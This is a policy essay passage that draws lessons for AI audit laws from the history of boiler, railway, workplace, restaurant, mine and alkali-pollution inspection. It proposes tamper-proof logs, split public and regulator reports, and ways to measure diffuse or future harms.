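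Two other parts of the 1852 Act were probably more important than they look. First, engineers and pilots now needed a licence from the inspectors, and would lose it if they failed to point out defects in their own boat. This let an inspector who visited for a day draw on what the crew had learned over a season. Second, supervising inspectors could board vessels that a local board had already approved. This was an early form of back-check, in which a second party repeats an inspection to test the first inspector's work.

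In 1871 Congress passed a third law, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*. It gave the supervising inspectors' rules the force of law once the Treasury approved them. It barred anyone with a financial interest in a steam vessel, or in a patented device that the Act required, from working as an inspector. An owner or inspector whose fraud or misconduct caused a death could now go to prison for up to ten years, as careless crew members already could. The Act also required each boat to carry a steam register that the crew could not access. It recorded every time the pressure went over the limit and the highest pressure reached. Until then, a captain could have run a boiler at dangerous pressures all year and lowered them on the day the inspector came.

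### What happened after 1852

Historians had long counted steamboat explosions but had no good measure of how much people travelled. Langlois and colleagues combined a corrected list of explosions with estimates of the miles that passengers and crew covered on the western rivers. Invention & Technology counts 185 boats that blew up on western waters over about three decades, against 45 in the rest of the country. Travel on the western rivers grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to nearly 2.8 billion in 1860, so the raw number of explosions is a poor measure of safety.

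Their figures work out at 103 explosions and about 1,190 deaths in the eight years from 1845 to 1852. The Act took effect on the western rivers in January 1853. Over the next eight years there were 47 explosions and about 580 deaths, although people travelled 72% further in total. The rate fell from 8.6 to 2.3 explosions per billion person-miles.

However, the rate had already fallen by more than 80% before the stronger law existed, from an average of about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29 to about 8 in 1848–52. Builders had improved their boilers in many small ways, such as making the ends of wrought iron instead of cast iron. Just before 1852, many boats acquired a "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boiler when the boat was at the dock. Glass water-level gauges became practical at about the same time. The share of boats with a single owner also rose, from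 17% in 1840 to 27% in 1860, and a sole owner has more reason to supervise the boat's engineer than someone who owns a fifth of it.

Langlois and colleagues tested whether the fall after 1852 was more than a continuation of this trend. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate contribution of several factors, to explain the logarithm of the explosion rate. The factors were time, the average age of the boats, how crowded the boats were, and a variable that equals one in 1853–60 and zero before. The coefficient on that last variable was −1.049. Since e^−1.049 is about 0.35, explosions were about 65% less frequent than the other factors would predict, with a margin of error running from a reduction of roughly a third to one of four-fifths. The estimated fall in deaths was 83%. A similar variable for the 1838 Act never had a significant effect.

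They also tested false start dates for the law. With 1848 or 1850, the effect was not statistically significant, and with 1854 or 1856 it was weaker than with the true date. This is decent evidence that something changed at about the right time. It doesn't establish the exact year, because the estimate for 1850 was still a fall of about 43%, though too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The paper is a first draft and contains some mistakes. One test checks whether separate equations for the years before and after the law fit the data better than a single equation. The paper reports a result of 5.31, but its printed figures give about 3.9. That is still above the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion still holds. The paper's table also gives exactly the same mileage for 1828 and 1830, although the fleet's tonnage had grown by more than a quarter. I would be surprised if these errors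 created the drop after 1852, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

The paper also projects the trend of the earlier years forward to estimate what might have happened without the law. Its projection amounts to about 130 explosions in 1853–60, compared with the actual 47. The gap narrowed from 1853, when the actual rate was 77% below the projected one, to 1860, when it was only 42% below. If the projected trend had continued, boats would have been as safe by about 1864 without the law as they actually were in 1853. On this reading, the Act brought progress forward by about a decade, which would have been well worth having for the people on board.

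### What the study cannot separate

Langlois and colleagues make a before-and-after comparison without a control group, although in principle they could have used the ferries, tugs and boats without passengers that Congress left out of the 1852 system. Anything else that changed on the rivers around 1852 could therefore account for some of the drop. The doctor pump is probably the best candidate, since it dealt with the problem that made docks so dangerous.

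Chance is a less convincing explanation, because the explosion rate in each of the eight years after 1852 was lower than in any of the 28 years up to then. Some of the initial improvement was surely luck, since legislators tend to act after bad years, and better years tend to follow whatever legislators do. About 238 people died in explosions on these rivers in 1852, and only about 10 in 1853.

Even if the Act caused the whole drop, it is hard to tell which part of it was responsible. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) says the Act reformed the engineers' profession, created the inspection service and introduced new procedures and devices, including the controversial Evans safety guard. Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the water-pressure test, which is plausible, but their regression cannot isolate its effect because it has one variable for the entire package.

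The figures also stop in 1860. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people, so the inspection system did not end disasters.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than government inspection. After an explosion killed some 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. From 1831 to 1836 its researchers ran experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. They also found that pumping water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, though many engineers had expected it to cause an explosion.

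The evidence for ranking research above inspection is thin. The regression does not include research. According to the paper, only 500 separate copies of the Institute's report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The report reached a wider audience only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. The research therefore can't explain much of the improvement before 1849, and its later effects overlap with those of the 1852 Act. Research and inspection also weren't really alternatives, since the Act required supervising inspectors to collect evidence from experienced people about why boilers exploded, and required the Treasury to report it to Congress with proposals for further rules.

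### British factories and voluntary inspection

Britain regulated boilers on passenger ships and railways but left those in factories alone. Bartrip gives these figures for boilers on land, from evidence to a parliamentary committee:

| Decade | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 |
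| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 |

Some of this increase reflects better records, and much of it the spread of steam power. But Bartrip finds that deaths rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869, so the spread of steam power does not seem to explain all of the increase.

The main response came from the owners. In January 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association, to inspect its members' boilers. A member paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and received a written report after each inspection. Fairbairn said openly that the association was also meant to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". He sent out 635 invitations, and 271 steam users had enrolled when the association began.

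Insurance companies soon offered a rival service that combined inspection with cover for explosions, and by 1864 the association had to offer a financial guarantee to compete. Having money at stake should have given the inspecting bodies a better reason to be thorough. However, many owners bought only a nominal policy, perhaps for £100, to get a cheap inspection, and with so little to lose, the insurer sometimes did not inspect.

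By 1870, fifteen years after the association began, private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers. Witnesses put the national total at between 100,000 and 200,000, so coverage was below 20% even on the lower estimate. One witness suggested that the owners who paid for inspection were the ones who looked after their boilers anyway.

This makes the inspectors' good safety record hard to interpret. If careful owners are more likely to enrol, inspected boilers will explode less often even if inspection has no effect. Explosions were also rare. There were about 48 a year among 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, so the average boiler had a chance of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000 of exploding in a given year. An inspector responsible for 1,000 average boilers would have seen an explosion only about once every two to four years, even if his inspections prevented none.

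Private inspectors who found a dangerous boiler could not condemn it. The chairman of one insurer told the committee that his company could only refuse to renew the policy, and that he knew of defective boilers that had kept running afterward, sometimes with disastrous results. Many owners wouldn't stop production long enough for an inspector to look inside the boiler, so the insurer had to drop the customer or inspect only the outside.

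Voluntary inspection also seems to have delayed compulsory inspection. A bill for government inspection failed in 1869 after the private inspection companies lobbied against it. In 1871 a parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection. Its chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee. Bartrip concludes that the association almost certainly delayed government action.

The strongest counterevidence is that British boilers eventually became safer without compulsory inspection. Deaths fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 41 a year in 1878–85, while the number of boilers kept growing. Parliament did not legislate until 1882, and then only for inquiries after an explosion. Bartrip mentions several possible reasons, including steel boilers, better riveting, more careful managers, better medical care and private inspection itself. Britain, like the western rivers,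 had an underlying trend towards safer boilers, but it had no sudden drop like the one on the rivers after 1852. Without a reliable count of British boilers for each year, the comparison can't show how many lives compulsory inspection would have saved there.

American factories also relied heavily on insurers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened a year after the *Sultana* disaster, and its inspectors set high standards for boilers, according to Design World. After a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state made rules for building boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first boiler code about a decade after the explosion, and states and cities gradually wrote it into law. Insurers' employees carried out many of the inspections. This arrangement avoided the main weakness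 of the British one, since careless owners could no longer decline inspection. It is harder to say how much the code itself reduced explosions, because materials and construction were also improving.

### From boilers to AI models

Universal coverage is the easiest of these lessons to apply to AI. British inspectors would have had to find 100,000 boilers in hotels, mills and cellars, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, all well known. A law can still leave gaps. The revenue threshold in Illinois works much like the 1852 Act's exemption for freight boats, which applied regardless of the boiler's condition. The example of the Manchester association also adds to the case against relying on voluntary audits, since legislators may treat such audits as a reason to delay legislation.

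The power to stop use matters at least as much. The 1852 inspectors could keep a boat from carrying passengers until its owner repaired it, while British inspectors could only withdraw. The Illinois Act includes no such power, requires no outside test and has the developer pay the auditor, so it looks more like the 1838 law than the 1852 one, although it adds a public report and much larger fines. The 1838 law made inspection compulsory but had no measurable effect. For AI, the power to stop use would be most useful before release, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has released them, whereas an inspector could hold a steamboat in port at any time.

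Governments could also copy the way Congress combined inspection with research. Auditors who inspect several developers will learn things that no single company knows, and a law could require them to share what they learn about failures, with trade secrets removed. A fairly direct equivalent of the steam register would be a log of every change to a model's filter that the developer's engineers can't edit. If they relaxed the filter a week after an audit, the next auditor would see the change in the log.

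The water-pressure test is much harder to copy. By the end of the 1830s, western steamboat engines had settled into a standard form, and inspectors could apply the same test to one boiler after another, year after year. They knew what failure looked like, and a boiler that withstood 165 pounds had a known margin over its limit of 110. AI developers change their models every few months, the models can cause harm in many unrelated ways, and nobody knows how to test one at one and a half times the strain it will meet in use. Routine controls are the parts of an AI company most like a boiler, such as who can copy the weights, whether the filter is switched on and whether staff ran the tests they promised. An inspector can check these against a fixed rule today and order a company to fix them without first settling how dangerous the model is.

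## Can publishing findings work without compelling anyone to change?

Publishing findings can make companies safer without anyone ordering them to change, but it seems to work only when readers can put pressure on the company. Studies of American workplaces and mines found sizeable improvements after safety violations became more visible, although inspectors with legal powers had collected the information. Publicity persuaded many nineteenth-century railway companies to install safety equipment, but the most reluctant ones waited for a statute.

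Publishing findings is attractive because it leaves others to decide how to respond. Even the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who distrusted most state interference, accepted compulsory warning labels on poisons.

### Inquiries after boiler explosions

Before 1882, the only official way to investigate a British factory boiler explosion was a coroner's inquest, which could be held only if somebody had died. Bartrip describes inquests as badly suited to the job. The coroner gathered whatever jurors he could find, few of them knew anything about boilers, and most of the witnesses knew even less. Juries almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. William Fairbairn, who founded the Manchester inspection association, complained that owners often took this verdict as "a licence for a repetition of neglect".

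Expert witnesses would have helped, but nobody had settled who should pay them. In 1869 jurors in Oxford asked for a scientific investigation, but the coroner replied that he had no authority to pay for one. The next year the Home Office refused to fund an expert for the coroner in Barnstaple. A month later it advised the coroner in Durham, where the county was willing to pay, to call two experts.

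The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 gave the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, the job of finding out why boilers burst. It required notice of explosions whether or not anyone had died, and the Board could then order an inquiry. From 1884 the Board published the results every year. Coroners still had to account for deaths, but they no longer had to work out the technical cause by themselves. The Act did not require anyone to inspect boilers or to test the people who ran them, and it left out domestic boilers and those in mines until 1890.

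Fairbairn had told the Home Secretary in 1864 that public reports on every explosion would make steam users "accountable", so that no further law would be needed. Trade unions had wanted much more than reports, but they backed the Act because an official finding of neglect would help injured workers prove their case against careless employers. Since 1880, these workers had been able to claim damages more easily.

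Bartrip's yearly figures give little sign that the reports prevented explosions:

| Year | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1876 | 40 | 95 |
| 1877 | 47 | 53 |
| 1878 | 52 | 49 |
| 1879 | 46 | 44 |
| 1880 | 36 | 71 |
| 1881 | 36 | 40 |
| 1882 | 39 | 37 |
| 1883 | 42 | 31 |
| 1884 | 37 | 24 |
| 1885 | 38 | 33 |

Deaths from boiler explosions were already falling before the Act passed in July 1882. They fell further afterwards, from an average of about 51 a year in 1877–81 to about 29 in 1883–85. The number of explosions did not fall, with 36 in each of the two years before the Act and between 37 and 42 in each of the three years after it. Compulsory notice may have brought in explosions that earlier lists had missed, which would hide a small improvement. Still, if owners had learned from the reports how to look after their boilers, fewer should have burst. Bartrip says the reports mostly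 described one accident after another and offered few general lessons, which may partly explain why explosions did not become less frequent.

### Railways before and after compulsion

Britain's railway inspectors had been publishing their findings for much longer. Parliament created their office in 1840, and the Board of Trade staffed it with army engineers. They could delay the opening of an unsafe new line, but once trains were running they could do little except investigate accidents, report on them and recommend improvements. For decades they recommended much the same things:

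- the block system, which keeps a train out of a stretch of track until the previous train has left it;
- interlocking, a mechanism that stops a signalman from setting points and signals that conflict;
- continuous automatic brakes, which act on every carriage and come on by themselves if the train breaks apart.

In the 1870s Parliament added to the publicity by requiring companies to file regular returns on their signalling and brakes, so anyone could see which companies lagged. By the late 1880s the block system and interlocking covered most of the busier passenger lines. Progress on brakes was slower. Companies disagreed about the best design, and some chose simpler brakes that stopped working if the train came apart.

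On 12 June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages, which lost their brakes, ran backwards down the hill and hit the next train. The collision killed about 80 people, many of them children. Within three months Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which let the Board of Trade order companies to adopt block signalling, interlocked points and signals, and continuous brakes on passenger lines.

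By then, the inspectors' reports had helped persuade much of the industry. They also gave Parliament a list of remedies that other companies had already tried, which is probably one reason it could legislate so quickly. But the company at Armagh had been free to ignore the reports.

Massachusetts set up a railroad commission in 1869 that relied almost entirely on publicity. It could investigate and recommend but had very little power to give orders. Its best-known member, Charles Francis Adams Jr., expected the published facts to move public opinion, with the legislature able to act if that failed. In August 1871 an express ran into the back of a stopped train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. The commission investigated and pressed the railroads to adopt air brakes and safer connections between carriages, and many passenger lines adopted them over the following years. The commission's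 influence may be overstated, because Adams himself wrote much of the history of this success, and air brakes were also spreading in other states.

Freight trains changed more slowly. Brakemen stood between the cars to couple them by hand, and thousands were injured every year. Automatic couplers and air brakes became standard only after a federal law, the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, required them. Passengers could complain to newspapers and sometimes choose another line, but brakemen had little influence over their employers. Freight cars also travelled over many companies' tracks, so a company that fitted new couplers gained little until the others fitted them too. The same problem would arise with any AI safeguard that slows a company relative to its rivals, such as longer testing before release, because publicity can embarrass the slowest company but cannot assure a careful one that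 the others will follow.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) compares how two companies responded to the board's reports on automated driving. Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations that followed a fatal crash in 2016. Uber, whose self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, promised to build a safety management system. Arizona had suspended Uber's tests after the crash, so Uber had more to gain from cooperating.

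### Press releases, grade cards and mine records

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) measured the effect of publicity on companies that were not themselves in the news. In 2009 OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, began sending the local and trade press a release about any workplace fined more than a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A factory fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but only the first was supposed to get a press release. Johnson compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, looking at later inspections of other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

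OSHA's offices did not strictly follow the rule of issuing press releases for fines above the cutoff, and a fine above it raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection within 5 kilometres of workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73% from the average of 2.3. Within 50 kilometres, the fall was about 30%. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as a single press release.

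The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The standard error in Johnson's online appendix implies a range from 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or from about a fifth of the average to more than all of it. Press releases had no measurable effect in areas where few of the inspected workplaces had unions, but violations fell by about three-quarters where unions were more common. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly responses from their workers.

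The best-known study of publicity, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County. In 1998 the county began to issue a card with a hygiene grade after each inspection, and each city in the county decided whether its restaurants had to display it. Before the cards, inspection scores had no effect on a restaurant's revenue. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B, and the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous, so the most important result was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness.

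Later research has weakened that result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before Los Angeles County introduced the cards, and that illness then fell across the whole region. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended their comparison with the rest of California but reported that the fall was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In a further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019), Handan-Nader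 and Ho question whether one county's cards could have caused so large a fall across the region at once.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, so the cards probably changed where people ate and how restaurants scored. But nobody has shown convincingly that fewer people fell ill. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, but there is some evidence that inspectors became more lenient, so the rise may only partly reflect better hygiene.

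The evidence from mines is stronger because it includes injuries. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly companies with publicly traded shares, to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The mine-safety agency already posted the same information on its website, usually within a day of the inspection, but the site ranked only 54,506th among American websites. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with other mines before and after the change. Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. The improvement raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

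Public anger about the explosion might have put more pressure on large listed companies than on others, even without the new rule. To check for this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 law that followed similar disasters but applied to every mine, and found no difference between listed companies and the others. They also found that a company's share price fell by an average of 0.41% when it reported an order about imminent danger. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when such an order appeared in a filing as when it appeared only on the agency's website.

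These studies measure what publicity adds to compulsory inspection, so they cannot show that publicity would work in place of inspection. OSHA's press releases came after inspectors had visited and fined the workplace. County inspectors visited Los Angeles restaurants about twice a year, and federal inspectors must visit underground mines at least four times a year.

Water pollution is closer to AI in one way, because it harms many people who never bought anything from the polluter. Ohio required facilities to post visible signs wherever they discharged waste water. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?*, a preliminary paper, estimates that violations fell by about a third and discharges by about 8%. This is encouraging, but a sign at a pipe gives residents a specific place to watch and company to complain about, which people at risk from an AI model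 usually lack.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City has tried combining AI audits with publicity. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13, less than 5% in both cases. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software is covered. When a report is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law, uses no such software, or has lawyers who found a reason why the law doesn't apply.

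Employers also had little to fear. The fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), and an audit could easily cost more. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. The audits that did appear were not much use to the job seekers they were for, who can't be expected to find or use them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

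Frontier developers can less easily argue that a law does not cover them, because the thresholds are numerical. The Illinois fines are also much larger. But because the Illinois Act sets the auditor no deadline, a reader who finds no report at the end of 2028 won't know whether the developer is hiding something or the auditor is still working. The state could fix most of this by publishing a list of the companies that owe a report, with a due date for each.

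### Who would act on an AI audit report?

Publicity works only if someone understands the finding, can act on it, and matters to the company. Diners in Los Angeles could read a hygiene grade in a restaurant's window and eat somewhere else. Most of the possible readers of an AI audit report are in a weaker position than those diners.

Ordinary users could understand that a company had skipped a safety test it had promised to run, and they could switch to a rival's chatbot in minutes. But they would have little reason to switch if the test concerned biological weapons, because the danger comes from what other people do with the model and is the same whichever chatbot they use themselves. Large business customers matter more to a developer and could require a clean audit in their contracts, but most would probably care more about leaks of their own data than about such risks.

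Investors reacted to the mine reports, but mining was those companies' main business. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a bad finding about one AI model might barely move their share prices. Investors could react more strongly if the company sold little besides AI, especially if the finding made a lawsuit or a delayed release seem likely.

The developers' own staff may be the best equivalent of Johnson's unions, because they can understand a technical report and their skills are scarce. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and the board agreed within days. This showed the staff's power, but they did not use it to demand an audit or a safer model. Employees who own shares may also lose money if a release is late. A published audit could still help worried employees, who could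 cite it without revealing anything confidential.

Officials and courts can act on published findings without market pressure. The Illinois attorney general can use a report of a broken commitment in a lawsuit, much as the British unions hoped to use boiler inquiries. This is probably the most dependable use for an AI audit report, but it is a form of compulsion.

### What an AI audit report should publish

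Some of what an auditor finds would help attackers or rivals, such as the wording of a request that gets past a filter or the way the company trained the model. A sensible rule would let the developer withhold these details but still require it to disclose whether a control failed.

The simplest way to apply this rule is to write the report in two versions, one for the public and a fuller one for the regulator. For the invented developer that promised to test its filter on 1,000 dangerous requests before each release, they might look like this:

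| Subject | Public version | Regulator's version |
|---|---|---|
| The promised test | Staff skipped it before one of four releases, with the model's name and the date | Test logs and the messages in which managers approved the release |
| The filter | It stopped 962 of 1,000 requests | The 38 requests that got through and the model's answers |
| Protection of the weights | One serious weakness, with a deadline for fixing it | A description of the weakness |
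| Access | What the auditor asked for and did not receive | The developer's reasons |
| Redactions | How many there are and the reason for each | The full text |

The public version is short, but a customer or journalist would learn more from it than from a general statement that controls were "operating as intended". The row on access matters because a clean report means little if the auditor could not see the relevant files. California's AB 1405 already requires auditors to describe such gaps in access, but only to the company. The developer should be able to request redactions, but the auditor or the regulator should decide on them. In Illinois, the developer makes the redactions itself.

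Even the regulator may not need its own copy of everything. A state agency that stored 38 requests known to get a model's help with a biological weapon would become a target for thieves. Officials could instead read the most dangerous pages on secure premises, as long as the developer could not refuse them access or alter the pages afterwards.

Some findings should be public eventually but not at once. Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software often tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. An audit law could treat weaknesses in the security of a model's weights the same way. The deadline needs to be firm, because otherwise a company could keep a finding secret by never fixing the problem.

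A single letter grade would be easier to read than a table of findings, but it would probably be a mistake for now. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, warned in Stanford GSB (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor. AI developers could do the same, and nobody yet agrees what an A should mean for a frontier model.

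Where the findings appear also matters. The mine records had little effect on investors until they appeared in the financial reports that investors already read. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, reports that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. An audit summary on a page that few people visit would satisfy the Illinois Act but might go unread. The law could also require the summary in the documents that business customers receive before they sign a contract and, for listed companies, in their filings to investors.

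Leaving publication to the developer would be risky. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that when Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to take part in its hygiene grades, only 58% of inspections led to a grade online. In Los Angeles, voluntary display of grades worked nearly as well as compulsory display, but restaurants may have expected a requirement soon.

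The strongest argument against publishing more is that staff may tell the auditor less. Macrae favours the approach of air crash investigators, who try to learn why an accident happened without assigning blame. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. An AI law could protect staff by keeping their names and interviews out of the public version. Protecting the company in the same way would be much harder to justify, because a finding that nobody can use against a company gives it little reason to change.

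## What can an auditor measure when harm is widely spread or has not yet happened?

An auditor can measure what comes out of a company, such as how often its safeguards fail, even when nobody can trace the resulting harm. Victorian inspectors controlled acid gas pollution this way, by measuring the gas in factory flues without having to prove whose crops it had killed. The method works less well for disasters that haven't happened yet, because even a million tests without a failure can't show that the chance of failure is below one in a million. An auditor then also has to judge an argument that the system is safe.

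Harm from a burst boiler is easier to assess than harm from air pollution. People see and hear the boiler burst, the victims are close by, and the boiler has a known owner. Pollution damage builds up over a wide area, and the gas may have come from any of a dozen chimneys.

### Measuring acid gas at the chimney

Alkali works made soda from salt by the Leblanc process, which gave off hydrogen chloride, an acid gas. In and around St Helens, Lancashire, the gas damaged vegetation and lowered land values. Lawsuits against the works mostly failed. A landowner had to prove both that the gas had caused the damage and which works had released it, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*.

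A local court briefly removed the need to prove whose gas had caused the damage. In January 1863 it awarded a farmer £11 for crops ruined by fumes from a copper smelter. The judge held that even if 50 firms had contributed, a victim could sue any one of them for the full sum, and that firm could then recover the others' shares from them. Hawes (1995) reports in *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* that a higher court overturned this rule in 1865. After that, a company was again liable only for damage that a victim could trace to it.

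The Alkali Act 1863 made it unnecessary to trace harm by requiring every alkali works to condense at least 95% of its acid gas, whether or not the gas had hurt anybody. The manufacturer William Gossage had already invented a tower in 1836 that could condense nearly all of it. To enforce the limit, the Board of Trade appointed the chemist Robert Angus Smith as inspector, with four sub-inspectors who each covered a region of Britain.

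Inspections began in March 1864. At first some works let 40% of their gas escape, and 16% was common. By February 1865 every works met the limit, and the average escape was 1.28%. Lord Derby, a landowner who had campaigned for the Act, read these results to the House of Lords that May, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Measured as gas, the weekly escape fell from about 1,000 tons to 43, or 96%. Derby gave the starting figure as 4,000 tons, but that figure was for liquid acid.

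The 1,000 tons was Smith's own estimate, because nobody had measured the gas before the Act. Smith wrote that very few manufacturers even knew how to condense it thoroughly, but Pontin's *Nuisance Law, Regulation, and the Invention of Prototypical Pollution Abatement Technology* argues that the threat of lawsuits had led many works, perhaps most, to condense their gas by 1860. Both could be right, because the works produced about 3,325 tons of gas a week, and Smith's estimate implies that they were already condensing about 70% of it. The Act probably completed a reduction that lawsuits had started.

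Part of the improvement came from telling owners what they were releasing. Smith found that some who thought they were blameless were releasing several times the legal amount. Compliance could also be cheap. The owner of one large works had been paying £150 a year in damages and spent £300 to bring the works within the limit.

Five inspectors could visit each works only occasionally, so a dishonest owner could release gas between visits. Alfred Fletcher, one of the sub-inspectors, built a device that drew samples from the flue over several days. The inspectors sealed it and left it in place.

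The percentage limit was also hard to check, because an inspector had to know how much gas the works had produced as well as how much had escaped. In 1874 Parliament introduced a limit on concentration, one-fifth of a grain (about 13 milligrams) of acid per cubic foot of air leaving the works, which an inspector could check with a sample from the flue. A works could in principle meet this limit by mixing in more air, but that would not have helped it meet a percentage limit. The *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* imposed both limits.

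The Act was less successful at controlling where the acid went next. In St Helens, manufacturers poured much of the condensed acid into a brook, where it mixed with sulphurous waste from the same works and gave off hydrogen sulphide. Hawes reports that people could smell the gas up to eight miles away. The inspectors had measured the chimney emissions correctly, but some of the pollution had moved to an outlet that the Act did not cover.

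### Were the inspectors too close to the manufacturers?

The 1874 Act also required manufacturers to use the "best practicable means" to keep other harmful gases out of the air. This standard set no numerical limit. A works had to do what was feasible with current methods, and the inspectors had wide discretion to decide what that meant. They could therefore demand more as technology improved, and could regulate gases that nobody yet knew how to control fully. But a neighbour could not easily check whether a works complied, or whether the inspector had been too lenient.

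Smith preferred advice to prosecution. He had brought only four prosecutions by the time of a royal commission in 1876, and this appalled his civil service colleagues, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*. After 1878 they instructed him to use the courts, but he remained reluctant.

Historians disagree about how much this closeness mattered. Garwood (2004), in *Green Crusaders or Captives of Industry?*, argues that arbitrating between industry and the environment strained the inspectors' scientific impartiality. In an extreme case in 1880, Smith decided that a chemical company at Seaham could keep operating without enough condensers as long as the wind blew the gas out to sea. His superiors overruled him three days later. Pontin is more favourable. He credits Smith and Fletcher with using their discretion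 to encourage cleaner technology, but thinks the inspectorate struggled to keep this up, for example with cement works.

Hawes blames the failure to control hydrogen sulphide in St Helens partly on Smith's manner, but also on expensive and uncertain remedies, a slump in the alkali trade, and superiors who sometimes ignored Smith's advice. Pollution had fallen considerably by the 1890s, but Hawes considers the decline of the Leblanc process an important reason.

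The inspectorate continued to prefer advice to prosecution for another century. It brought nine prosecutions in the five years from 1967 to 1971, and the average fine did not exceed £86 in any year (Hansard, 1972). The minister also refused to give trade unions the inspectors' reports on factories, because most contained confidential information. A year later he told Parliament that a mainly punitive system would be "neither desirable nor effective" (Hansard, 1973).

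The low number of prosecutions is weak evidence that the inspectors were captured, since the works did meet the limit for hydrogen chloride. The contrast between the two gases is more informative, because cooperation worked for the gas that had a cheap remedy and a number showing whether a works had adopted it, and failed for the gas that had neither. AI auditors will also depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine, so it would help if at least some of their findings were numbers that others could check.

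### Which harms from AI can anyone trace?

Some harms from AI are easy to trace to their source, while others are spread so widely that they are hard to trace, or have never happened.

| Harm | Example | Could a victim trace it? | What to measure at the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable incident | An AI agent deletes a customer's files | Usually | Incidents, near misses and how quickly the company fixes the cause |
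| Widely spread misuse | Fraudsters use a model to write thousands of scam messages | Rarely | How often safeguards fail, in tests and in real use |
| Rare catastrophe | A thief copies a model's weights and uses the model to help start an epidemic | Perhaps, but far too late | Security tests, control of internal use and the failure rate of each barrier |

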